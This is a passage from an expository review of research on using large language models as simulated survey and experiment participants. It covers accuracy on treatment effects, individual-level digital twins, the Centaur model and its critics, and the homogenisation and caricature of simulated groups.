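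Another of their experiments, a dictator game, gives better evidence against simple memorisation. In this game, one person chooses how to divide money between two people, for example 400 for the other player and 600 for herself, or 700 and 300. The original study is almost certainly in the training data of all four models they tried, yet without a persona the models chose quite differently from its human participants. This suggests that the models were not reciting the results, but it also means that they simulated people poorly.

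Horton and colleagues improved the simulated participants by mixing three personas, one that cared only about fairness, one about the total payout and one about its own payout. They chose the proportions that best fitted the human choices, which for GPT-4o were 10% fairness, 37% total payout and 53% own payout. They then tested the mixtures on more complicated games from the same study. The mean squared error fell from 0.182 to 0.094, so the typical error in the share choosing an option fell from about 43 percentage points to 31, which is still very large.

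Their minimum-wage experiment shows that the direction of an effect is easier to get right than its size. Across 43 models, simulated employers who had to pay at least $15 an hour hired more experienced dishwashers, which agrees with a field experiment on real employers. The gain in experience was about one month, but about three months when the prompt also mentioned the typical wage for the job.

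### Seventy survey experiments

Measuring how often simulated participants get a treatment effect right takes many experiments, not just a handful of famous ones. For *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) assembled 70 experiments that other researchers had run on nationally representative samples of Americans. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. Hewitt and colleagues gave GPT-4 a profile of an imaginary participant and the text of one condition, and had it predict the participant's response. They averaged these predictions for each condition and subtracted one average from another to get the predicted treatment effect.

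An earlier version of Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (2026) reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real values across 476 effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters. The 2026 version covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It also reports strong correlations, including with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

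The collection allowed a much better test for memorisation, because GPT-4's training data ended at a known date and many of the results came out later, so GPT-4 cannot have memorised them. For the studies that were unpublished at that date, the correlation was 0.90 in the 2024 version, and the 2026 version reports that it remained high. A preregistration already online could have revealed the direction the researchers expected, but not what they found.

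GPT-4 may still have relied on older experiments with similar messages. This is acceptable for a modeller if the next intervention also resembles something in the literature. The test works only for models whose training data ends before the experiments were published, so repeating it with a newer model requires newer experiments.

Ashokkumar and colleagues also tried this on 15 megastudies, large experiments that compare many interventions at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. taz's *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft* describes the drop in accuracy as considerable. Megastudies may be closer to what policymakers need, since they usually have one goal and must choose among many ways of reaching it. A forecaster can do well across 70 unrelated experiments by knowing which kinds of experiment have large effects, without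 being able to tell which of 40 reminders will get the most people vaccinated.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, tested predictions of 276 field experiments, which, unlike surveys, measure what people do in their ordinary lives. *The AI interviewer* reports that the accuracy was about 78% and that complex social issues were among the harder cases. The experiments came from published papers, so memorisation is a greater concern than in the test on unpublished studies.

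### Why a high correlation can hide the wrong magnitude

GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the 2026 study. Human forecasters overestimate effects too, as taz notes.

A correlation of 0.85 does not rule this out. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, whatever the line's slope or starting point. Suppose four messages raise the share of people willing to be vaccinated by 0, 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and in a simulation they raise it by 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each simulated effect is 2 points more than twice the real one, so the correlation is 1. The simulation ranks the messages correctly but overstates every effect, and it gives the useless message an effect of 2 points, the same as the second-best message's real effect.

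The size of an effect matters once the simulated people are inside a formal model. Suppose each infected person infects 1.1 others, and an appeal to stay at home cuts this number by 6% in a real population. It falls to 1.03, and the epidemic keeps growing. If the simulated public responds twice as strongly, the number falls to 0.97 and the simulated epidemic dies out.

Halving every prediction would correct the exaggeration if it were always the same. A modeller can only check this with human data, and would have to assume that the same correction applies to the new intervention. Even then, a correlation of 0.85 leaves about 28% of the variation between effects unexplained.

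### The 156 psychology and management experiments

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 experiments from leading journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. Participants in each experiment read a short scenario and respond to it. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) gives the study's replication rates as 73% to 81% for main effects and 46% to 63% for interactions. An interaction is an effect that depends on something else, such as a warning that works on new employees but not experienced ones. A formal model with different kinds of people depends on simulated participants reproducing interactions accurately.

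Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report a more serious problem. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in the human studies were significant in the simulations. A researcher might have 100 hypotheses, half of them true. If simulations find a significant effect for 81% of the true ones and 83% of the false ones, they will support about 41 true hypotheses and 42 false ones, so a significant result will not help the researcher tell which hypotheses are true. This is a worst case, since both figures are maximums and may come from different models. Some of the human studies may also have been too small to detect a real effect.

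One likely cause is that simulated people vary too little. Suppose the average answers in two groups of 100 differ by 0.1. If the standard deviation within each group is 1, a gap of that size could easily be chance. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the same gap is statistically significant. Effect sizes are often expressed in standard deviations, and on that scale the effect also grows from 0.1 to 0.33. Cui's simulated effects were indeed too large. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between those effects and the human ones at roughly 0.5, well below the 0.85 for the survey experiments.

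The original studies were already in print, so memorisation should have helped the models, but it evidently did not stop them from finding effects that the original researchers had not found. The collection is also becoming less useful as a test, because *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) puts 63 of the collection's studies in a training set. Success on those studies would be weak evidence that the model can predict new experiments.

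Hullman and colleagues argue that a simulation that agrees with past experiments may still be biased on the next one. They consider simulations more suitable for exploring ideas before a human study. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) use simulations this way in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, but without relying on the simulated answers. Their program looks for survey questions that simulated participants interpret in different ways, so that researchers can reword them before recruiting anyone.

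### Games that depend on what others will do

Participants in most of these experiments respond to a text, but in a market or a bank run, people also have to guess what others will do. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this kind of guessing in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, using a game that the economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012.

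Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets an extra 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19 and collect 39. Someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. The request roughly indicates how many steps ahead the player has thought.

In Arad and Rubinstein's experiment, 32% of the students asked for 17, 30% for 18, 12% for 19 and 6% for 20. In the equilibrium predicted by standard game theory, half of the players would ask for 15 or 16, but only 7% of the students did. Most of the language models chose 19 or 20, which corresponds to one step of reasoning or none. Gao and colleagues tried many models and several ways of making them more human, but nearly all failed to reproduce the human distribution, even though the models may have learned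 about the published game.

Experiments from operations management show a similar weakness. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) repeated nine of them with 11 models. Larger models did better. The smallest of four Qwen models failed on six experiments, and the largest failed on two. Nearly all the models failed at least once, most often on an experiment about how waiting time affects whether people buy. A long wait is unpleasant, but it may also be a sign that other customers know the product is good.

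In *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026) repeated the waiting-time experiment with newer models, including GPT-5. The simulated customers behaved like the real ones only when the prompt went beyond the usual task instructions, both describing the design of the experiment and guiding the model through the reasoning. In a simpler task about prices, describing the design was enough.

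This is useful, but if the modeller has to explain how people think about a queue, part of the theory of behaviour comes from the modeller rather than the language model, as it would with a hand-written rule. That part will be right only if the modeller already understands how people reason in that situation.

### Newer models and better-established effects

Some published findings are wrong, so a simulation that fails to replicate one is not necessarily at fault. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) therefore scored only hypotheses that later human studies had supported. They reconstructed 12 studies with 45 such hypotheses and ran the studies on ten models, mostly small or inexpensive ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano.

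Their first score measures whether the human and simulated data lead to the same conclusion. In its simplest form it is

PAS = π(h) · π(a) + (1 − π(h)) · (1 − π(a))

where π(h) is the probability that the effect exists given the human data, and π(a) is the same probability given the simulated data. If these are 0.95 and 0.90, the score is 0.86. If the simulated data point the other way, with a probability of 0.10, it is 0.14. For effects with a direction, a longer version also penalises simulations that get the direction wrong.

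The average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, so even the best simulation would be expected to reach the human conclusion on about 59% of the tests. Individual tests tended to show either strong agreement or strong disagreement. Many models did worst on strategic games, in line with Gao's results.

The other score compares the sizes of the effects. It is 1 if the simulated effects all match the human ones and 0 if they are no closer than unrelated numbers would be. The four vaccine messages, whose real and simulated effects were perfectly correlated, would score 0.27 on the basic version of this measure. The best result for any model was 0.29.

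The human results used as the benchmark are also uncertain. One of the 12 studies found that people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses instead of gains. Its effect size was 1.05, but later estimates range from 0.31 to 0.97. A simulation could therefore lose points for being closer to the true effect than the original study was.

More detailed personas did not reliably improve agreement. Adding a backstory to Gemini 3 Flash's simulated participants raised the model's agreement score from 0.50 to 0.67 on studies of individual judgement but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 on strategic games. A modeller who chose the backstory for its results on the judgement studies would therefore have simulated the games much less accurately.

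## Tests on individuals, and models trained on human choices

A simulated population can match the real percentages but be wrong about which people do what. Suppose half of a town stays home during an epidemic, and most of those people live with an elderly relative. A simulation in which a random half stays home would get the percentage right, but more of its elderly would die. A formal model in which differences between people matter therefore needs simulated people who differ in the way real people do. Researchers test this by comparing each simulated person with the particular human it represents.

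### Two-hour interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours, asking for their life story and their views on current issues, and made up follow-up questions. The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a widely used survey of American attitudes, along with a personality test, five economic games for real money and five published experiments. Two weeks later they did all of these again.

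The researchers put each transcript into a prompt and had a language model answer as that person. They posted the first version of the study in 2024, and the current one uses Claude Opus 5.5. They also tried other personas, including one with only demographic details and one with the person's answers to other survey questions. To keep the test fair, they dropped GSS questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. These are the results for the remaining 150 questions:

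| Source of the prediction | Correct answers (%) | Normalised accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0 | 44 |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3 | 75 |
| Demographic details | 60.4 | 76 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 | 87 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 87 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8 | 92 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 100 |

The last column adjusts for people's inconsistency. Suppose Maria answers 150 questions and, two weeks later, gives the same answer to 120 of them, or 80%. If her simulation matches 105 of her original answers, or 70%, its normalised accuracy is 70 divided by 80, or 87.5%. The first version of the study reported a score of 85%.

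With Maria's consistency, a score of 85% would mean that the simulation got 68% of the answers right. The score is also a poor measure of how well the simulation predicts Maria in particular, because giving everybody the most common answer already scores 75%. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer (59.3%) and the person's own consistency (79.5%) is closed by the simulation. Demographic details close about a twentieth of that gap, the interview closes half, and the interview and survey answers together close two thirds.

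As in the product surveys, a simulation can score above 100%. Someone who gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times out of ten will repeat herself only 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a simulation that always gave her usual answer would match her 90% of the time.

The interview helps partly because it contains facts about the participant. The researchers estimate that the transcripts contain the answer to about one question in ten and give a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Cutting a random 80% of each transcript only lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.1%. A 24-minute interview still might not be enough, since a random fifth of a long conversation touches on many subjects.

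The interviews helped with personality too. The correlation between simulated and real traits rose from 0.73 with demographic details to 0.86 with interviews and survey answers, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test. But the extra information did not help in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the richest personas. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21.

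This is a serious gap for anyone simulating a market, because the games were the part of the study where participants' choices cost them money. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal people's stated values but not how they act on them when there are incentives. The simulations also exaggerated the treatment effects in the five experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic details and 4.9 with the richest personas.

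### Digital twins with new questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports much less favourable results. Gupta (2026) covered the study for Science News in *AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*. It involved 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. GPT-4.1 played each person's twin, with all of that person's answers in its prompt. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

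Peng and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the average gap between people's answers and their twins' answers by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the two sets of answers for each outcome.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
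|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a language model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographic details, which could easily be chance. They did raise the correlation, and the researchers illustrate how with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. With demographic details alone, their simulated twins might both say 3. With the full persona, the twins might say 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off in both cases, but the full persona puts them in the right order.

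However, a correlation of 0.197 is too weak to rank people reliably. If the answers followed a bell curve, the twins would rank two randomly chosen people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The twins' averages were not very accurate either. Peng and colleagues calculate that they were roughly as accurate as the average of ten real people.

These twins did much worse than Park's, but part of the gap arises because the two studies measure different things. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's original study calculated its correlations across questions for each person, which gives higher numbers. A simulation can do well on that measure by reproducing common patterns, such as most people trusting scientists more than Congress, without capturing anything specific to the individual. Some of Peng's 164 outcomes may also vary within the same person from one occasion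 to the next, which would limit the correlation for any twin.

The choice of language model may also explain some of the difference. The answers of Peng's twins were closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no persona than to those of the people they simulated. Park and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 for the same problem. They found it when they gave the model only demographic details, but not with the richest personas, which agreed with their humans 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Still, Peng's group tried several newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and no setup raised the correlation above 0.232.

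The larger reason is probably that Park and Peng asked different kinds of questions. Park's simulations predicted attitudes to politics, religion and family from a long conversation about the person's life, or from answers to neighbouring questions in the same survey. Peng's twins had to react to new material. In one of the 19 studies, people tended to stick with a preselected option and their twins did not, yet the twins showed the same effect strongly in a classic experiment that their training data probably described. Simulating how people respond to a new policy in a formal model is closer to Peng's test.

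### Centaur

Both studies gave a language model more information about a person. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on choices from psychology experiments. Nature published the paper in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

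The training data, Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The researchers wrote out every participant's whole session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. In one experiment, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens and learn after each decision how many points it earned. During training, only the human choices counted towards the model's error, so Centaur learned to predict how likely a participant was to make each possible choice next, given the session so far, which is the response distribution a formal model needs.

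Cognitive scientists usually write a separate model for each kind of task. A common one for choosing between slot machines keeps an estimated value V for each machine and updates it after every payout r:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is the learning rate. If a machine has an estimated value of 50 and pays 80, and α is 0.2, the estimate rises to 56. A second equation turns the values into choice probabilities. A reader can see from the equations why the model picks a machine, but the model can't predict decisions about planting trees.

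Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with 14 models, mostly of this kind, on participants they had kept out of the training data. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without fine-tuning 0.58 and the cognitive models 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 56% and 57% for the actual choice. Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

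They then moved further from the training data:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The percentages are again typical probabilities that the models gave to the actual choice. The new story replaced spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur did better than Llama every time, so some of what it learned in fine-tuning clearly carried over to new settings.

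The comparison with cognitive models favours Centaur. Binz and colleagues gave each cognitive model one set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur reads the participant's earlier choices and can adapt to that person's habits. In the test with a third slot machine, they used parameters from a game with two. The resulting 38% is barely above the 33% for random guessing, so a modeller who could refit the cognitive model would expect a smaller gap.

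*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) uses a measure that takes guessing into account:

(ln k − NLL) / ln k

where k is the number of options and NLL is the negative log-likelihood. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. In the magic carpet task, with two options per choice, Centaur gets 0.26, the cognitive model 0.12 and Llama 0.09. Most of what people did remained unpredicted, although some of it may be unpredictable.

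### Prediction and simulation

In all these tests, Centaur was given the real participant's earlier choices. A simulated person inside a formal model has no real participant behind it, so the language model must build on its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues tried this in three tasks and reported human-like results. In a slot machine game, Centaur explored unfamiliar options about as much as people do. In a game about predicting another player's moves, it predicted human moves correctly 64% of the time and an artificial player's moves 35% of the time. People also found the artificial player harder to predict.

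*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports worse results when Centaur plays the participant. In one task the better option becomes the worse one partway through, and in some runs Centaur never adapted. Its simulated behaviour also fell short in the slot machine game that Binz's group had used, although it predicted as well as the specialised model there. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in the training data, requires people to notice that a sorting rule has changed. The specialised model was better at prediction too on this test, and Centaur kept applying the old rule much more often than people do. A simulated public with this fault would keep behaving as before after a government changed the rules.

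### Does Centaur respond to the task?

People in a long experiment repeat themselves or alternate between keys, so their choices can be partly predicted from their other choices alone. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, trace much of Centaur's advantage to these patterns. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the researchers removed the task from the prompt, but in other tasks it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the history of choices.

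Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran three versions of this test on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. They removed the instructions, replaced them with an order to press J every time, or removed everything except the sequence of keys. In the first two versions, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the keys, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions.

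The order to press J seems weak evidence that Centaur doesn't understand the task. Centaur predicts what a participant will do, and the rest of the prompt showed someone who did not always press J, so it could predict better by ignoring the order. When only the instructions were missing, Centaur could still infer a good deal about the task from the descriptions of trees and points. The test with only the sequence of keys is more convincing, because the prompt no longer described a task. But Centaur predicted significantly better with the original prompt in all four tasks, so it was not relying on sequences alone.

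People often repeat their past choices, and a model should include this habit. But a model that relies on repetition alone can fail when the situation changes. A simulated shopper who buys the same coffee every week because she bought it last week will look accurate for months, then keep buying it when the price doubles. High accuracy on ordinary sequences of choices cannot rule out this failure.

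Other critics object that Centaur is not a theory of the mind, however well it predicts. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur has no explicit mechanism and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that two systems can behave alike without working alike. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that Centaur behaves very implausibly when given absurd instructions, because it lacks basic human limits. A modeller who only wants predictions does not need a theory of the mind, but the implausible behaviour is still a practical problem, since simulations often explore situations that nobody has been in.

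Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a formal reply, and they did not answer Live Science's questions before it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* They acknowledge in their original paper that Psych-101 lacks information about individual differences, so Centaur can only learn about a person from their choices during the session. A larger successor, Psych-201, addresses this. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) describes it as covering 208,021 participants, with their ages, nationalities and questionnaire answers.

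### What training adds to prompting

Park and colleagues gave a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, the same interviews and survey answers with and without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy on the GSS from 69.0% to 75.2%, which is higher than Claude Opus 5.5 reached by prompting. Fine-tuning did not replace information about the individual, since the model reached only 62.2% when fine-tuned with demographic details alone.

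Those 6 points came from training on other participants' answers to the same questions used in the test. A modeller who has such answers may not need a language model, because decision trees, an older machine-learning method, reached 72.6% from demographic details and other survey answers. In the economic games, fine-tuning reduced the average error to 0.24 by making the model give nearly everyone the same answer, which is no use to a modeller who wants simulated people to differ.

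For studies absent from the training data, fine-tuning mostly improves predictions of the distribution of answers. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) tested models on 40 such studies. A fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model matched the human distributions 13.2% better than GPT-4o. Its distance from them was 0.151, close to the estimated minimum of 0.125. Its accuracy on individual responses did not necessarily improve.

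Other attempts to extend the gain to new situations have not worked well. Peng's group built twins on Centaur, and these did worse than twins built on GPT, perhaps because of Centaur's older base model or the unfamiliar format. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the earlier survey, but the tuned model did not beat the best prompted version. In *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, Rajan and Ruaño (2026) found that tuning made their simulated depositors less realistic, so they used an ordinary model.

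Predicting how new participants will behave in a familiar experiment is much easier than predicting behaviour in a new experiment, and developers do not always separate the two tests. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, which presents the newest of these models, splits its training and test data by participant where participants can be identified. For a formal model, the more useful test would hold out a whole kind of situation, such as every experiment in which a price rises, and check whether the simulated people react as real ones did.

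## Homogenisation and caricature

Errors in simulating individuals cancel out across a large population only if they point in different directions. Researchers have found two kinds of error that do not cancel out. Homogenisation means simulated people vary less than the real people they represent. Caricature means simulated members of a group show its stereotypical traits more strongly than real members do.

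Homogenisation makes simulated people more alike, and caricature exaggerates the differences between groups. A language model can do both by giving every simulated person the most likely answer for their persona. Suppose 60% of a country's rural residents and 40% of its city residents oppose a new tax. In the simulation, all the rural residents would oppose it and none of the city residents would. This removes the disagreement within each group and widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 100. Choosing the most likely answer can also hide a difference between groups. If 60% of one group and 70% of the other opposed the tax, everyone in both simulated groups would oppose it, so homogenisation can occur without caricature.

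### Measuring the two distortions

The variance of a population's answers has two parts, the variance within groups and the variance between the groups' averages. Statisticians call the share that lies between groups η² (eta squared):

η² = between / (between + within)

Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a scale from 1 to 10. They average 4.8 and 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2 within each group. The variance is 0.04 between groups and 4 within them, so η², the between-group share of the total, is about 1%. If a simulation gives averages of 4 and 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, η² rises to 80%, although the total variance falls from 4.04 to 1.25. Because η² rises both when groups move apart and when their members become more alike, a high value isn't enough to identify which distortion caused it. A careful test reports the gap between groups and the spread within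 them separately.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared η² for real and simulated people on questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, only demographic details. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulations. On whether men should earn the money while women look after the home, the figures were about 10% for real people and 60–69% in the simulations.

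The gaps between groups were also too large. When asked how far the government should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, and simulated ones by 74. Across all questions, Sonnet's median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the US survey and 2.5 times in the international one. Chance probably inflates these medians, though it isn't a plausible explanation for the 74-point gap. Each question had only about 100 simulated respondents, or about 14 for each of the seven political groups, and the highest and lowest of seven groups that small will differ a good deal by chance.

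Other researchers have found less caricature. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) reports that simulated well-being varied much too little but largely kept its relationship to people's social and economic position. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a preregistered study, simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people do. Yet their answers correctly predicted which questions would divide groups, and in which direction, for three of the four kinds of group tested. Homogenisation seems to occur more consistently than caricature.

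### Caricature in written answers

Simulated people also write text, where caricature is harder to measure. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduces a method for measuring it and applies the method to GPT-4. When asked for an online comment about computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about that topic when simulating "a person" but about identity and activism when simulating a nonbinary person.

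The first measure, individuation, is how accurately a classifier can tell a persona's comments from those of an unspecified person on the same topic. A score of 50% means the persona makes no detectable difference. A high score alone does not show caricature, because real groups may also write differently about some topics.

The second measure, exaggeration, uses three sets of comments: the persona's on the topic (S), an unspecified person's on the topic (D), and the persona's with no topic given (P). Cheng and colleagues found the words that best distinguish D from P and used them to build a scale that runs from the topic to the persona. They then compared the average positions of the three sets:

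exaggeration = (S − D) / (P − D)

A score of 0 means the persona writes about the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means it writes as if it had been given no topic. If S is at 0.1, D at −0.2 and P at 0.3, the score is 0.6.

In simulated interviews, the classifier identified every persona more than 95% of the time, but exaggeration varied more. In the online comments, exaggeration was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. It was also higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones. This is fairly encouraging for formal models, in which a simulated person usually has to make a specific decision.

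The method has a major limitation because it compares GPT-4 with itself rather than with real members of the group. It can also miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women wrote about housework, including one who was delighted with her new vacuum cleaner, yet their exaggeration scores were low.

A newer study, *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), compared the associations that real and simulated people gave to unfamiliar material. The simulated people within each group were too similar to one another. The simulated groups also resembled each other in their direct associations, as the real groups did, but a further analysis showed that the model separated them sharply along stereotypes it had invented.

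### Groups as outsiders imagine them

A simulated group may resemble what other people think of its members rather than the members themselves. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) with 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. For each identity, the researchers also collected 100 answers from each of four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open-weight models).

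One question was what it is like to have a particular identity in American society today. The researchers used six measures of similarity on each of the four models, for a total of 24 comparisons per identity. The simulated answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to the group's own answers in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. These comparisons are not independent tests because the six measures were applied to the same texts.

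On political questions, the effect persisted for nonbinary people and people with impaired vision, and also appeared for women and Generation Z. It mostly disappeared for White people. It did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase it positively. GPT-4 gave an example of the outsiders' view when it answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision and mentioned not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. A transport model that used this persona for blind passengers might partly reproduce what sighted people imagine about them.

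Wang and colleagues also found that all four models gave less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. For example, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five categories the researchers used. Simulated nonbinary people often complained that others ignored their pronouns, as if all nonbinary people had the same experience. Real participants pointed out that not all nonbinary people use "they", and one participant used both "he" and "they".

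### How common the loss of variety is

In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with some evidence about people. All fourteen checked averages, but only nine examined variance, and seven of those found less variance than in people. One of the other two had not compared its variance directly with human data. Wu and colleagues chose papers from leading conferences and other highly cited work, including one of their own, so the sample is not random. Still, their finding agrees with the survey results of Bisbee and Pew, which showed too little spread and missing answers.

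One reviewed study used a game in which players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the peaks in human guesses at 33, 50 and 66, but chose the numbers between them much less often than people did. In *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026), simulated responses varied 20 to 300 times less than human ones.

Simulated people can also be too consistent across questions. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), believing misinformation and sharing it were much more strongly correlated in simulated people than in real ones. Statistical models based on people's characteristics also explained far more of the variation in simulated answers than in real ones. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a similar result for simulated philosophers, whose views on different questions were too strongly correlated.

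Checking one question at a time cannot reveal which answers go together. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* therefore mapped opinions in Singapore, placing two answers close together if the same people tended to give both. The simulated averages were moderately accurate, but the map of the simulated population looked little like the map of the real population.

### Where the distortions come from

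Wang and colleagues argue that language models flatten groups because training them to predict text rewards likely answers and so discourages a wide range of them. Wu and colleagues make much the same argument. But this explanation is incomplete, because the training penalty is lowest when the model matches the true mix of answers in the text. That penalty is the negative log-likelihood, which Binz's group also used to test Centaur. Suppose 70% of a group's members write that they support a policy and 30% that they oppose it. If the model gives these answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, the average penalty is 0.61. If it gives them 90% and 10%, the penalty rises to 0.76, because the model gives the rarer answer too little probability.

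The mix in the text may still differ from the mix in the population, and the text rarely reveals its writer's identity, such as their race or disability. Someone who writes "a blind person" is often describing somebody else. Wang and colleagues say this is why models reproduce the outsiders' view, and they have some experimental support. When they replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, the models' answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants. Names common among White Americans did not help as consistently.

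Preference tuning is a more convincing cause of flattening. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers that people prefer, with no built-in reward for matching the mix of answers a group would give. If raters prefer a balanced answer to a blunt one, tuning makes the balanced answer more likely for every persona. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave especially flat answers, and they suspect this kind of tuning is the cause. Aher's group suspected it of causing hyper-accuracy. But one of the small models, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, was trained on data with the moralising examples removed, and its answers were also flatter than people's, so removing those examples is evidently not enough to prevent flattening.

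Demographic labels add to the problem because a persona with only an age, a job and a level of education leaves most of the person unspecified. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that the model fills the gaps with familiar but inaccurate assumptions about such people, a tendency they call stereotype completion. *SimBench* (2025) found that models simulated specific demographic groups less accurately than the general population, although it deliberately used the questions on which groups differ most.

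*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such labels on seven models, using 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The study counted how often a person's simulated answers were closer than their real answers to the group's median answers. The baseline, from comparing people with other real members of their group, is about 50%. With a demographic profile, the figure was 81% for GPT-5.1 and 83% for Qwen2.5-72B.

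Part of this is unavoidable. If a forecaster knows only someone's demographic details, the best single guess is close to the typical answer for their group, so even an ideal forecaster would score high. A modeller goes wrong by treating a thousand best guesses as a population. In the tax example, the best guess for every rural resident is "opposes it", which is wrong for 40% of them.

### What the remedies achieve

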